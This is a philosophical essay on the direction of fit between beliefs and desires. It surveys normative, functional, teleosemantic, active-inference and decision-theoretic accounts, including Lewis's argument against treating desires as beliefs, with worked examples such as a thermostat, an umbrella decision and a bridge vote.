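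On Gregory's account, we have a reason to change a belief that doesn't match the world, whereas a desire gives us a reason to change something else. This asymmetry suits the normative claim, because mismatch counts against beliefs but not against desires. But Frost has a general objection to defining directions of fit in terms of reasons. If we already understand how reasons for belief differ from reasons for action, we don't need directions of fit to explain the difference, and if we don't, appealing to reasons won't help.

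Paar's *Normative Direction of Fit in Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* applies Gregory's definition to theories that define being good as being fitting to desire. Paar finds it a particularly good match for the theories of this kind that take reasons as basic. This is because the desire in their definition of goodness is then also a matter of reasons. The match shows that Gregory's account combines well with other views, but it isn't independent evidence for the account. Gregory has since gone further, arguing in *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?* that desires are beliefs about reasons.

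### One "ought" in two directions

Frost's main objection applies to both Searle and Humberstone. Talk of two directions suggests a single relation with its terms swapped, so that in one case the mind ought to fit the world and in the other the world ought to fit the mind. If so, a single kind of "ought" must work in both directions, but Frost goes through the candidates and finds none that does.

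A moral "ought" fails for desires because the world ought not to change to fit a murderer's desire. It also works badly for beliefs. The Victorian writer W. K. Clifford thought it a sin against mankind to believe things without evidence, but few people would say this of Sam's opinion about the weather. An "ought" of benefit fails because false beliefs can do people good. An "ought" of biological usefulness fails because a false belief may help an animal survive and a fulfilled desire may kill it. Appeals to rationality, like appeals to reasons, require us to know already how rational belief differs from rational action.

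This leaves only a standard of correctness, like the standard for playing Beethoven's *Hammerklavier* sonata correctly. Rosen doubts that such standards are norms, since a pianist who wants to amuse a friend may have good reason to play the piece wrongly, and one who botches the opening has no obligation to start again. Frost treats correctness as a limiting case of a norm. A false belief is incorrect in itself, unlike a false sentence written on paper, even if nothing follows about what the believer should do next.

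But correctness doesn't apply in both directions either. Anscombe imagined a man who wants to buy shark tackle in Oxford, where no shop sells any. If his desire set a standard for something in the world, we should be able to point to the thing that falls short of it, but there is no purchase to point to. When a belief is false, there is always something incorrect, namely the belief.

In another of Frost's examples, someone who can no longer get into last year's jeans protests that they *ought* to fit. Frost calls this petulant. It makes sense to demand something only of a being that can recognize the demand and do something to meet it, and jeans can't. Beliefs can't either. Sam's belief that it is sunny cannot turn itself into the belief that it is raining, but Sam can drop one and adopt the other, so the demand is on him. With desires, too, only the person who has the desire and can act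 on it could meet a demand, so in neither case is it "the world" that ought to do something.

This is a convincing case against the mirror image, but it weakens the normative claim less than Frost's verdict that direction of fit is "a hopeless idea" would suggest. Frost requires a theory of direction of fit to be symmetrical, and so rules out lopsided accounts. Someone who only wants to know why mismatch counts against beliefs alone doesn't need symmetry, and might even expect a lopsided answer. Fileva mentions one such answer in a note to *A State of Besire*, that beliefs ought to be true, while desires simply do aim at their own fulfilment, since otherwise they would not be desires. She adds that the asymmetry may make all talk of directions look suspect, and Frost would agree.

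### A record and a performance

Frost argues that philosophers went wrong by misreading Anscombe as comparing two states of mind, the detective's and the shopper's. On Frost's reading, she compares the detective's record, which stands for a belief, with what the shopper does, not with his list or any state of mind the list expresses. She is therefore comparing a kind of state with a kind of event. Beliefs and actions can both be mistaken, and on this reading neither kind of mistake involves a fault in the world.

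Anscombe thought that a mistake in action need not come from a mistaken belief. She describes a person who says to herself "Now I press Button A" and presses Button B. That person might have confused the buttons, so Frost suggests a clearer case, in which the person knows where Button A is but clumsily stubs her thumb on the side of the machine. Her beliefs are all true, but she still fails to do what she said she was doing.

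On this reading, a man can wish for butter all year without anyone having made a mistake, because a wish sets no standard for anybody's performance. If he decides to buy butter and comes home with margarine, his purchase falls short of what he set out to do, but until he decides, there is nothing to fall short. Frost likewise says that failing to carry out the murderous wish is not like getting stage fright, unless the person has resolved to go through with it. This reading fits the ordinary judgments better than any of the mirror-image theories does, although it gives desire a much smaller role. Beliefs and actions can be mistaken and desires cannot, so the contrast between what can be mistaken and what cannot no longer matches the contrast between mind and world.

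Grano (2026), in *Direction of fit and the grammar of attitude reports*, examines a definition from linguistics, proposed by Friederike Moltmann, that leads to a similar division. On her account, a belief has the mind-to-world direction because it is correct if and only if it is true. A request has the opposite direction because an action performed in response to it is correct if and only if it satisfies the request. The thing that is correct or incorrect is therefore the belief in one case and the action in the other. Moltmann limits the condition on actions to things like requests, since hopes and desires don't quite fit it. She says only that hopes and desires involve a positive emotional response to their own fulfilment.

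English usage supports the first half. "Ann's belief was correct" means that what Ann believed was true. "Ann's desire was correct" sounds odd, and it doesn't mean that she got what she wanted. Grano asks whether the distinction also explains why we say that Pat believes *that it will rain* but wants *it to rain*. The distinction explains these verbs quite well, but others less well. People hope *that* something will happen and also hope *to* do things. "Ann has good reason to hope that she will be a doctor one day" can mean that she probably will be, as the same sentence with "believe" does, yet nobody calls a hope correct. "Pretend" and "dream" take a "that" clause, as "believe" does, but a dream is not incorrect for failing to match the world. Archer was troubled by similar attitudes. The grammar is evidence that speakers measure beliefs by truth and don't measure desires by fulfilment,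 but it doesn't explain why.

Some of Frost's critics of symmetry think that norms run both ways in a single case. In *Refitting the Mirrors*, Miracchi and Carter argue that purposeful activities carry mind-to-world norms as well as world-to-mind ones, and that thinking of action as essentially bending the world to one's mind is a moral as well as a theoretical error. Anscombe's own proviso also suggests that both kinds of norm apply. If the shopper finds that the only butter in the shop is rancid and buys it because it is on the list, he has done badly even though his purchase matches the list.

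### Whether the rule or the difference comes first

Sobel and Copp raise an objection that would apply even to a rule that sorted every case correctly. They grant that beliefs and desires are subject to different norms, but they say a state is subject to the norms of belief because it is a belief, not the other way around. They compare this with murder. Murders are wrong, while other killings may not be, because of some non-moral difference, such as what the killer intended. Likewise, if beliefs ought to track the world and desires need not, some non-normative difference must explain this, for instance that beliefs can track the world and desires can't.

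For example, the speedometer from earlier is faulty when it does not match the car's speed, but the road sign is not. Someone who asked why would not be satisfied to hear that speedometers ought to match the car's speed. The answer would mention that the speedometer's makers connected it to the wheels so that drivers could read their speed from it.

A normative theorist can accept the objection and keep most of the theory, as Zangwill has done. In 1998 he held what he now calls the strong version of his view, on which having a belief is the same thing as being subject to certain rational norms. He abandoned it because it cannot accommodate the thought that people are subject to rational requirements *because of* what they believe and want. By 2005 he had replaced it with a weak version, on which beliefs and desires have a non-normative nature that explains why their owners are subject to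 the norms. The norms remain essential, because nothing could have the nature of a belief without subjecting its owner to them.

Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen objected that the weak version breaks Hume's rule against deducing what ought to be from what is. If a description of someone's mind is not normative, it cannot follow from the description that he is irrational. Zangwill answers that the rule holds for morality but not for rationality. For example, if a man is angry with someone but does not believe that this person has wronged him, we can deduce that his anger is irrational. The example is persuasive, but it depends on agreement about what anger is, and a critic could say that we have built a norm into the concept.

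Another reply is to reject the comparison with murder. Some things do seem to be what they are because of rules. A bishop in chess is the piece that may move only diagonally, and no fact about the carved wood explains why it must. Perhaps beliefs are also defined by rules. But people made up the rules of chess and could have made up others, whereas nobody decided that false beliefs should count as mistakes.

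Frost gives a version of this reply that doesn't depend on anyone making rules. On this view, minds like ours have a fallible capacity to know things, which a person can exercise perfectly or imperfectly. Someone who exercises it perfectly knows that p, while someone who exercises it imperfectly has a false belief, which keeps her from knowing on that occasion. Since the capacity is for knowledge and not for error, its exercises are already better or worse, and there is no more basic, neutral description of belief from which the norm has to be derived. Frost's opponents hope to give such a description, perhaps by saying that our beliefs come from processes that usually produce true ones. If they succeeded, Sobel and Copp would have the non-normative difference they ask for.

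With the weak version, then, Zangwill concedes that something about beliefs other than the norms explains why falsity counts against them, but this concession leaves open what it is. Sobel and Copp suggest in passing that believing something is taking it to be true. Fred takes it to be true that it will stay dry, and a man who only wishes for dry weather does not. But the man at the convention takes it to be true, in a way, that he is Harry Potter, and to explain how believing differs from that, we are likely to mention either how belief responds to evidence or how it ought to respond.

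## Why an agent would need one state that yields to the world and one that does not

Sobel and Copp asked for a difference between beliefs and desires that does not itself consist of norms. One candidate is that the two have different uses. An agent that sets out to change something has to keep track of both the current situation and the result it is working toward, and one state can't easily do both. This explanation doesn't depend on having a mind, so a heating system can illustrate it.

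Suppose someone has set a thermostat to 20 degrees. The room is at 17, but the thermometer is faulty and reads 19. The thermostat runs the furnace while the reading is below the set point and stops it when the two are equal. Neither number matches the room. The reading should fall to 17, because if it stays 2 degrees too high, the furnace will stop when the room is only at 18. The set point should stay at 20, so that the furnace warms the room to match it. If the set point also moved to 17, the furnace would not run.

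It would be just as bad if neither number followed the room. If the needle were stuck at 19, the furnace would keep running past 20 degrees and past 30, because no amount of heat would raise the reading to the set point.

More generally, an agent needs a record that changes when it doesn't match the world and a goal that stays the same when the world doesn't match it. Anscombe's shopper looks in his basket, finds no butter, and changes his opinion about what is in it, but he keeps his list. If he kept believing that the basket had no butter, whatever he saw in it, he would never stop buying butter. Creatures would rarely get what they needed if their records did not change to match the world, or if they dropped their goals whenever the world did not match them. This suggests a reason for the tendencies that Smith described but did not explain.

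The philosopher Ruth Millikan developed a biological version of this idea. On her theory, a thing's function is whatever things of its kind have done that explains why the kind still exists. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, gives the example of the eyeblink reflex, whose function is to protect the eye even though most blinks keep nothing out. Her belief that there is an umbrella in the hall closet can help her stay dry, or work out whether Susan returned the umbrella, only if there is an umbrella in the closet. A desire's function is to help bring about its own fulfilment, although most desires may never do so, and some, like the desire to square the circle, never could.

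If that is the function of a desire, a desire that stays unfulfilled has not done what desires are for, but this does not make it defective in the way a false belief is. A belief is a reliable guide only while it matches the world, so a mismatch prevents it from doing its job. A desire normally operates while the world does not match it, just as the furnace runs only while the room is cold.

This does not mean that thermostats have desires. Ward (2026) argues that calling a state a *directive* representation, one that represents what is to be done, is useful because it helps to explain how a system reaches the same outcome when conditions inside or outside it vary. To count, the state must contribute to the outcome in a way that we can separate from any particular behaviour. A set point that can only switch on one furnace might fail this test, whereas an animal's thirst might pass, because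 it can lead the animal to walk to a river, dig in a dry stream bed or lick dew off leaves. Ward concludes that we should attribute directive representations much more sparingly. The furnace example still illustrates why a target has to persist, in animals as well, whether or not a thermostat can think.

### Whether belief aims at truth by nature

Many philosophers would instead explain the asymmetry by saying that belief by its nature aims at truth. Bernard Williams used this idea in "Deciding to Believe" (1973) to argue that nobody can believe things at will. If a man knew he could give himself a belief whether or not it was true, he could not regard the result as a belief, because he could not take it to represent reality. David Velleman, in "On the Aim of Belief" (2000), used the idea to distinguish belief from supposing and imagining, in which people also treat propositions as true.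 On his account, to believe something is to treat it as true with the aim of getting the truth right. The believer need not intend this, as long as the systems that produce his beliefs regulate them for truth.

The functional explanation is compatible with this view and suggests why there should be states with such an aim. The regulation Velleman describes is roughly the connection between a good thermometer and the temperature of the room. Williams's claim also makes practical sense, because a record that its owner could set as he liked would not help him get what he wants. If someone in a cold room pushed the thermometer's needle up to 20 because he wanted the room to be warm, the furnace it controls would stop and he would stay cold.

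The two views seem to disagree about useful falsehoods. If a record exists to serve its owner's ends, perhaps it should be false whenever that would serve them better. But an agent with separate targets can change a target and keep its record accurate. A householder who worries about frozen pipes might like a thermometer that reads 2 degrees low, since it would keep the room 2 degrees warmer. He could get the same result by raising the set point by 2 degrees, and the thermometer would still be right when he wanted to know whether to open a window. People use the same beliefs in pursuing many desires, so a falsehood that suits one desire is likely to get in the way of others.

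This argument shows why accuracy is a good policy, but not why a false belief is a mistake even when it benefits the believer. Millikan can reply that the function belongs to the mechanisms that form beliefs. Those mechanisms survived because they produced true beliefs often enough, so they fail when they produce a false one, even if it helps the believer. But then whether a belief is a mistake depends on the history of these mechanisms. If a creature exactly like one of us had formed by chance an hour ago, its states would have no functions on her theory, and it could not be mistaken about anything. Philosophers who think belief aims at truth can say that the creature would have beliefs, some of them false, and I suspect most people would agree.

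A more important limit of the functional explanation is that it shows why some target must persist when the world doesn't match it, but not which target is right. The heating system would work equally well with the set point at 12 or at 35. The explanation also allows that something other than a mismatch could correct a target. If the people in the room find 20 degrees stuffy, as Sam found the London sun unbearable, they can turn the dial down to 18, and the system will go on working. The explanation therefore supports the causal and normative claims but doesn't settle the exclusive claim, that the world corrects only beliefs. An agent also need not keep pursuing a target after learning that it can't be reached. A shopper who learns that no shop in town has butter should stop looking for it, though he may go on wishing he had some.

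### Signals that describe and direct at once

The heating system has a separate part for each job, but some animals seem to use one state or signal for both. Millikan calls such a state or signal a *pushmi-pullyu* representation, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. When a hen finds food, she calls her chicks. The call describes the world, because it works properly only if there is food where she is, and it directs the chicks, because its function is to make them come and eat. A honeybee's dance similarly shows other bees where nectar is and directs them to it.

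Millikan calls the two directions of fit *descriptive* and *directive*. *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* explains them by dividing the work between the producer of a sign and its consumer. With a descriptive sign, the producer has to make the sign match the world so that the consumer can do its own job. With a directive sign, the consumer has to make the world match the sign. This gives a literal sense to Searle's remark that beliefs and desires differ in who is responsible for the fit. When a hen calls her chicks to food, she is responsible for calling only when there is food, and the chicks are responsible for coming.

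Millikan assumes that a hen's food call moves a chick directly, without the chick first forming a belief that there is food nearby, recalling that it wants to eat, and inferring that it should go. She argues that such signals are therefore more primitive than beliefs and desires. An animal that stores facts and goals separately can use them only by combining them, so it must already be able to make simple practical inferences. In return, it can keep information it has no immediate use for and have goals it does not yet know how to reach.

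The bee may be less simple than the chick. Millikan reports evidence that the dance causes a bee to mark the nectar on an inner map, but she argues that if the bee uses the mark only to fly to the nectar, the mark is itself a pushmi-pullyu representation. She also reports evidence that a bee ignores a dance that points to a place where it has found a large body of water. The bee seems to check the description against what it already knows before it acts, which suggests that it has some purely descriptive states.

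An agent that uses these signals still needs a state that persists when a signal doesn't match the world. If the nectar is gone when a bee arrives, the dance misled it and is of no further use, but the bee will still follow the next one. Its readiness to follow dances persists, and no single dance represents that readiness.

Millikan thinks that people also have states that both guide action and describe the world. An intention guides what someone does, and it also describes the future, so they can plan around it. Someone who intends to buy butter can decide to bake a cake because they expect to have butter, and it would be wasteful for the brain to store the same plan again as a forecast. Some sentences also have both functions. Someone who says "We don't eat peas with our fingers" to a child is describing what people do and telling the child what to do.

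In *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Artiga argues that Millikan cannot limit the category to simple representations. If those are pushmi-pullyu states, then the central principles of her kind of theory imply that all representations are, and the distinction between beliefs and desires would need some other basis. That would be a problem for her theory of what gives a state its content. It would not undermine the observation that a chick can respond to a call without drawing an inference, which is the best reason for thinking that separate beliefs and desires came later.

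### Laitinen's argument against double direction of fit

The hen's call has two contents, that there is food here and that the chicks should come. Defenders of besires similarly say that a moral belief motivates people to bring about something other than its own truth. But the two contents of an intention are the same, and Searle claims the same of *declarations*, utterances that make something the case by representing it as the case, as when a priest marries a couple by pronouncing them married. In an example from the philosopher Raimo Tuomela, squirrel pelts are money in a certain group because the group accepts that they are.

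Laitinen argues in *Against representations with two directions of fit* that no state can have both directions towards one content. The two directions differ only in what should happen when there is a mismatch, so if a state had both, the state and the world should both change. Suppose a single dial served as both thermometer and set point, and stood at 20 in a room at 17. As a record, it should move to 17. As a target, it should lead the furnace to heat the room to 20. If both happened, the dial would stand at 17 in a room at 20, and both would have to change back.

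One reply is that a declaration can't fail to match the world, because a priest with no power to marry people has not really declared anyone married. Laitinen answers that we can still ask what should happen if one did. A god whose beliefs were never false would still have beliefs, and we can say that a false one ought to change if there were one. Searle told Laitinen privately that declarations can fail, and that the fault is sometimes in the representation and sometimes in the world. Laitinen thinks this means that a declaration expresses two representations, each with one direction of fit. He adds that causing something is different from having a direction of fit towards it. A stone can break a window without representing anything, so the power of declarations to create marriages and money does not show that they have two directions of fit.

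Intentions show why an agent needs both states when a plan starts to go wrong. Suppose a woman intends to catch the nine o'clock train and has told a friend when to meet her. If she oversleeps, she should warn the friend that she will probably be late, and she should also hurry. She should warn the friend because the evidence has undermined her forecast that she will catch the train, and she should hurry because catching it is still her goal. One state could serve as both forecast and goal while everything was going to plan, but now the forecast has to change while the goal stays the same.

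Laitinen deliberately ignores questions of degree, so his argument applies to contents that either hold or do not, such as whether there are bananas in a basket. When the content is a quantity, the agent's state and the world can each move part of the way toward the other.

### One error and two ways to reduce it

A theory in neuroscience called *active inference* takes up this possibility. It grew out of *predictive coding*, according to which the brain perceives by predicting its sensory input and correcting the prediction when the input differs. Karl Friston and others extended this to action, proposing that a creature can also reduce the error by changing the input. On their view, perception and action are two ways of reducing prediction error.

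In the simplest case, the error is

E = ½(x − μ)²

where μ is the expected value and x is the actual one. With μ at 20 and x at 17, E is 4.5. The slope of E with respect to μ is −(x − μ), or 3, so lowering μ reduces the error. The slope with respect to x is x − μ, or −3, so raising x reduces it equally fast. The error is zero if μ falls to 17, and it is also zero if x rises to 20. Nothing in the formula says which should happen.

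*Human-Robot Kinaesthetic Interaction Based on Free Energy Principle* (2023) applies the free energy principle to a robot in physical contact with a person. A simpler, imaginary robot, built to shake hands, expects a grip of 10 on some scale and senses a grip of 4. Its designers have to decide how much of this gap of 6 the robot will close by lowering its expectation and how much by squeezing harder. If lowering the expectation closes 80 per cent of the gap, the expectation falls by 4.8, to 5.2, and the robot squeezes until the grip has risen by 1.2, also to 5.2.

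| Share of the gap the expectation absorbs | Final expectation and grip | What the handshake is like |
|---|---|---|
| 0 per cent | 10 | The robot squeezes as hard as it expected to |
| 50 per cent | 7 | The two meet halfway |
| 80 per cent | 5.2 | The robot mostly gives way |
| 100 per cent | 4 | The robot adds nothing |

The robot's one state both yields and resists, but it doesn't oscillate as Laitinen's argument would suggest. If the expectation closes a share *a* of the gap and the hand closes a share *b*, the remaining gap is 6(1 − a − b), which is zero when the shares add up to 1. In Laitinen's case both shares are 1, so the gap alternates between −6 and 6 forever. If the sum of the shares is between 0 and 2, the gap shrinks each time the process repeats.

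The compromise has a drawback. At 5.2, the robot has no record that the other person's grip was 4 and no longer has its target of 10. If it carries its new expectation into the next handshake and meets another grip of 4, it will settle at 4.24, and after a third such handshake at about 4.05, so a few weak grips are enough to weaken its own. To keep offering a firm handshake while learning how firmly other people grip, the robot would have to store its target separately from its estimate of their grip.

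### Whether such models do without desires

Shea (2013), in *Perception versus action*, accepts that perception and action may share a computation, but argues that they use it with different directions of fit. In perception, expectations change continually to match the input. In action, the goal stays fixed while the body changes the input. This leads to a difference in behaviour, because a creature can cancel a perceptual error without moving but must move to cancel an error in action. Shea says that any states in between would still lie on a scale from goals to descriptions. A theory of this kind still has to explain why a given prediction has one direction of fit rather than the other. The same question arises for language models, which developers first train to predict text.

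Shea uses the distinction to answer the dark room problem. If creatures only want to avoid prediction errors, they should sit in a dark room, where everything is easy to predict. But when a creature's blood sugar falls below a fixed target, it can't get rid of the error by changing its expectation, so it has to leave the room to eat.

Defenders of active inference usually explain why one state does not yield to the world by its *precision*, the weight the brain gives to a prediction or to the evidence against it. To pick up a cup, on this view, the brain predicts the sensations of already holding it, and gives that prediction so much weight that reflexes move the arm until it comes true. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark conclude that there is "no essential difference" between desires and predictions. Andy Clark also defends this view in *Beyond desire* (2020), which describes desires as webs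 of prior "beliefs", some of them placed so as to cause actions, so that a single construct serves as both belief and desire.

Yon, Heyes and Press, in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, object that precision is zero-sum. Giving more weight to the prediction that my hand is on the mug means giving less to the evidence that it is by my side. So while a prediction is working as a desire, it can't also be a belief that responds to evidence. The theory therefore holds that the brain turns down its perception of a movement until the movement is complete. But people can watch their hands as they reach, and correct the movement if something unexpected disturbs it. Yon and colleagues also mention people with drug addictions who feel compelled to take a drug they expect no pleasure from. They allow that some levels of the brain may not separate beliefs from desires, so the evidence about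 reaching counts only against the view that no level does.

Colin Klein's objection concerns learning. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, summarize it with the prediction "when I am thirsty, I drink water". To make someone drink, this prediction has to withstand the evidence that she is thirsty and not drinking. But if she learns that the water is contaminated, the prediction has to change. The theorist could add an exception for contaminated water, but would then need exceptions for every other circumstance too. If desires are separate from beliefs, she can come to prefer bottled drinks without changing her other beliefs. Klein's argument counts against replacing desires entirely with predictions, and it shows again that a state can withstand a mismatch with the world without withstanding all evidence.

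Some of the dispute is about words. In this literature, a "belief" is a probability distribution, and Junker and colleagues point out that a probability distribution can have either direction of fit, depending on how the rest of the system uses it. They distinguish two kinds of model. In the *optimistic* kind, a creature acts because it stubbornly predicts good outcomes, such as a full stomach. In the *preference* kind, which Friston and colleagues introduced in 2015, the agent favours plans that should reduce its uncertainty and plans whose expected results are close to its preferred outcomes, which it stores separately from its picture of the world.

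Junker and colleagues illustrate the second kind with an agent that prefers to see red but lives in entirely blue surroundings. As it explores, it learns to expect blue everywhere but still prefers red. It therefore has a record that has yielded and a target that hasn't, whatever its designers call them. *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology* (Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion. It distinguishes models of motor control, which may need no desires, from models of decision-making, whose mathematics has no term called "desire" but has terms that play that role. *Born to act* (Krupnik, 2025) still holds that the dichotomy between belief and desire is unnecessary, and defines desire as a kind of inference that starts from the agent's feelings.

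Storing beliefs and desires separately is not enough if both change by the same rule. In simulations by Sajid and colleagues, an agent learns its preferences much as it learns about its surroundings, and comes to prefer the outcomes it observes most often. If it meets obstacles more often than its goal, it learns to seek out obstacles. Junker and colleagues imagine such an agent ordering at random in an Italian village's only restaurant. It orders spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, concludes that it likes spaghetti, and eats it every night from then on. The equivalent in the heating system would be a set point that drifted towards the thermometer's readings. An agent can want what it doesn't expect only if its desires change by a different rule, and most of the preference models don't specify that rule.

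## What evidence does to probabilities and to utilities

Decision theory has an exact rule for changing beliefs but none for changing basic desires. It represents beliefs as credences, or probabilities from 0 to 1, and desires as utilities, or numbers for how strongly an agent prefers each outcome. New evidence changes the credences but not the utilities of outcomes.

Suppose Sam is going out and has to decide whether to take an umbrella. Carrying it lowers his utility by 1 whatever the weather, and getting wet lowers it by 10.

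| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | −1 | −1 |
| Leave it at home | −10 | 0 |

The *expected utility* of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of −1, and leaving it has an expected utility of −10 times Sam's credence in rain. If that credence is 0.05, leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of −0.5, so he prefers to leave it. He would prefer to take it if his credence were above 0.1.

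Then he looks at a weather radar, which shows a band of cloud coming towards him. Suppose it rains on 200 out of 4,000 mornings like this one, and the radar shows such a band on 171 of the wet mornings and 19 of the dry ones. So it rains on 171 of the 190 mornings with a band, or 90 per cent. *Conditioning*, the standard rule for using evidence, gives the same answer. When an agent learns E, its new credence in A should be its old credence in A given E, which is P(A and E)/P(E). For Sam this is 0.04275/0.0475, or 0.9. Leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of −9, so he wants to take it.

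Sam's wish about the umbrella has reversed, although all four numbers in the table are the same. The wish was a derived desire, and the evidence changed it by changing the credence it depended on. He dislikes getting wet as much as before and still prefers sunshine. Hume's example of a man who stops longing for a fruit when he learns how it tastes is similar, except that decision theory allows for degrees of conviction.

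The fixed utilities can also be used to measure what evidence is worth. If Sam never looked at the radar, he would always leave the umbrella at home and would lose 2,000 units over the 4,000 mornings from getting wet. If he looks and takes the umbrella only when he sees a band, he loses 190 from carrying it and 290 from the 29 wet mornings when no band appeared, a total of 480. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) recounts that I. J. Good demonstrated in 1967 that free information cannot lower an agent's expected utility. The result assumes that the agent's choice doesn't alter the probabilities of the states, which holds here because Sam's umbrella has no effect on the rain. It also assumes that the agent's utilities stay the same throughout. If looking at the radar changed how much Sam minded getting wet, he would have no fixed standard for judging whether looking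 had helped.

### Why the utilities stay put

Decision theorists assume, rather than derive, that evidence doesn't change basic desires. In *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, Karni (2008) lists this as one of the ideas that such a theory combines, saying that new information affects a person's preferences through beliefs rather than tastes. The formula for conditioning contains only credences, so it cannot change a utility.

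*Supposition and Choice* follows the philosopher Richard Jeffrey in distinguishing two ways expected value can change. A *doxastic* change comes from a change in probabilities, and a *valuational* change comes from a change in the underlying values. The theory therefore allows basic desires to change, but it gives no rule for when they should. The simulated agents that came to prefer whatever they observed most often violated no law of probability, so we need something else to explain what was wrong with their preferences.

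It is also difficult to find a clear counterexample to the assumption, because a decision theorist can always describe the outcomes more finely. In Jeffrey's theory every proposition has both a credence and a value. The value of A is the average value of the different ways in which A could be true, weighted by how probable each of them is given A:

V(A) = Σ V(A and Sᵢ) P(Sᵢ | A)

Suppose Sam gives a value of 5 to pleasant sunshine and −5 to unbearable sunshine, and thinks that any sunshine has an 80 per cent chance of being pleasant, so that sunshine has a value of 3 for him. If he finds out that today's sunshine is unbearable, its value drops to −5, but he still gives pleasant sunshine 5 and unbearable sunshine −5. Schwarz explains in *A note on the scaling of desirability* that we can factor out the effect of someone's beliefs by looking at maximally specific propositions, which leave nothing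 about the outcome open.

This treatment works well if Sam had some idea that sunshine could be unbearable. It is less convincing if the possibility had never crossed his mind, because the theorist must then assign him a utility for something he had never considered. London and Mohseni drop that requirement. Their agent starts with a coarse list of options and can think about them in more detail before choosing. In their example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange, and each thinks dividing it is worth no more than fighting over it. On reflection, the arborist realizes she mainly wants the seeds and the baker realizes he mainly wants the rind. Dividing the orange now covers one option that suits both and another that suits neither.

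London and Mohseni assume that the value an agent now assigns to an option equals the value she expects to assign it after thinking about it. Suppose the arborist values dividing the orange at 0, then discovers that taking the fruit is worth 4 to her and taking the rind is worth −4. If the two are equally probable, the average is still 0, but she can now propose the division worth 4. London and Mohseni prove that thinking further about one's best option always has positive expected value if one is uncertain what one will find and gives up nothing of value by thinking.

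The arborist's utilities have become more detailed without any mismatch between her desires and the world. But her basic desires probably haven't been corrected. London and Mohseni describe the process as adding precision to commitments that an agent already endorses, and the arborist presumably cared about propagating rare trees before she saw the orange.

### Lewis's argument against desires as credences

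The asymmetry would disappear if the desire for A were the credence that A is good. Evidence about what is good would then correct basic desires just as the radar corrects Sam's opinion about rain. Some philosophers think, for reasons unconnected with decision theory, that desires are beliefs. *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?* leaves aside the decision-theoretic objection that David Lewis raised in "Desire as Belief" (1988) and "Desire as Belief II" (1996).

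Write G for the proposition that A is good. On the view Lewis attacked, a rational agent's value for A always equals her credence in G, so V(A) = P(G). This requires values that lie between 0 and 1, but we can rescale any bounded set of values to fit. Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, restate his argument in a few steps:

1. V(A) = P(G), both before and after the agent learns anything.
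2. Learning that A is true does not change V(A). Bradley and List call this *invariance*.
3. So learning that A is true does not change P(G) either. In other words, P(G | A) = P(G), which means that A and G are probabilistically independent.
4. This must hold for every credence function that the agent could come to have, but ordinary evidence can turn a credence function for which it holds into one for which it doesn't.

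For example, suppose Maria gives credence 0.5 to the proposition that the town will build a bridge and 0.5 to the proposition that building it would be good, and she treats the two as independent. Each of the four combinations then has probability 0.25. Someone she trusts tells her that at least one of the propositions is true. This eliminates the combination in which both are false, and each of the other three now has probability 1/3.

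| | The bridge is good | The bridge is not good |
|---|---|---|
| The town builds it | 0.25 → 0.333 | 0.25 → 0.333 |
| The town doesn't build it | 0.25 → 0.333 | 0.25 → 0 |

Maria's credence that the bridge is good is now 0.667, so by the first step she wants it to degree 0.667. But the bridge is good in only half of the cases in which the town builds it. If she learned that the town was going to build it, she would want it only to degree 0.5, and the second step does not allow this change.

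Lewis concluded that the view "collapses into contradiction" except in trivial cases. His first, harder proof used a form of updating in which evidence makes a proposition more or less probable without making it certain. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, explain that when such evidence arrives, P(G) changes as a linear function and V(A) as one linear function divided by another, so the two don't stay equal. They add that it doesn't help to require only that V(A) be close or proportional to P(G), because V(A) can be much larger or much smaller than P(G).

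### Replies to Lewis

The simplest reply is to change the equation. Price (1989), in *Defending desire-as-belief*, proposed in effect that the desire for A should match the credence that A is good *given A*, so that V(A) = P(G | A). In Maria's case this is 0.5 both before and after she hears the news, and it is still 0.5 if she learns that the town will build the bridge. Lewis's contradiction does not arise, because learning A does not change anyone's credence in G given A.

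Jeffrey's formula for value also yields Price's equation if every outcome is either good, with value 1, or not good, with value 0. In *Desire, belief and expectation*, Broome (1991) defends the more general idea that a rational person desires things to the extent of their expected goodness. Broome thinks that Humeans and anti-Humeans should both accept this, so it is a safe reply but not a very informative one. A Humean can say that "good" just means whatever the person basically wants, in which case evidence affects only derived desires, as it did with the umbrella. Someone who thinks that goodness is a fact independent of anyone's desires can accept the same equation and say that the evidence corrects the desire itself. Even Broome's version may need defending, since *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis* (Nissan-Rozen 2015) shows that it can hold together with three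 other reasonable conditions only in trivial cases.

Other critics reject invariance. Whether it is true depends on what V measures. If V(A) is the average value of the outcomes in which A holds, learning A doesn't change it, because the average already assumes A. If V(A) measures how welcome the news of A would be, learning A should reduce it to zero, since A is no longer news. *Desire Expectation Invariance* argues that Lewis's premise is false. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, likewise argues that the proof depends on an assumption that is false according to principles Lewis accepted.

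Bradley and List's reply is more useful for deciding what the world can correct. They separate plain facts, such as whether the town builds the bridge, from evaluative ones, such as whether bridges are good, and consider an agent who treats the two as independent. She gives each complete possibility the probability of its plain facts multiplied by the probability of its evaluative facts. If she learns only plain facts, her credences about what is good don't change, so V(A) = P(G) and invariance can both hold. They point out that Lewis's agents learn propositions that mix the two kinds of fact, as Maria's news does.

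Although this agent's desires are beliefs, plain facts never correct her basic desires, just as Hume would have said, because learning those facts doesn't change any of her credences about what is good. Ordinary evidence could bear on basic desires only if plain facts were evidence about what is good. Bradley and List accept that this may be so, but then they would have to give up invariance. They describe someone judging athletes by their results in the decathlon. If she expects to be good at the high jump and poor at the 100 metres, she may prefer a standard of athleticism that favours jumpers. If she learns that she will do well in the 100 metres, she may prefer one that favours sprinters. Her values do change with her credences, but she sounds biased rather than better informed.

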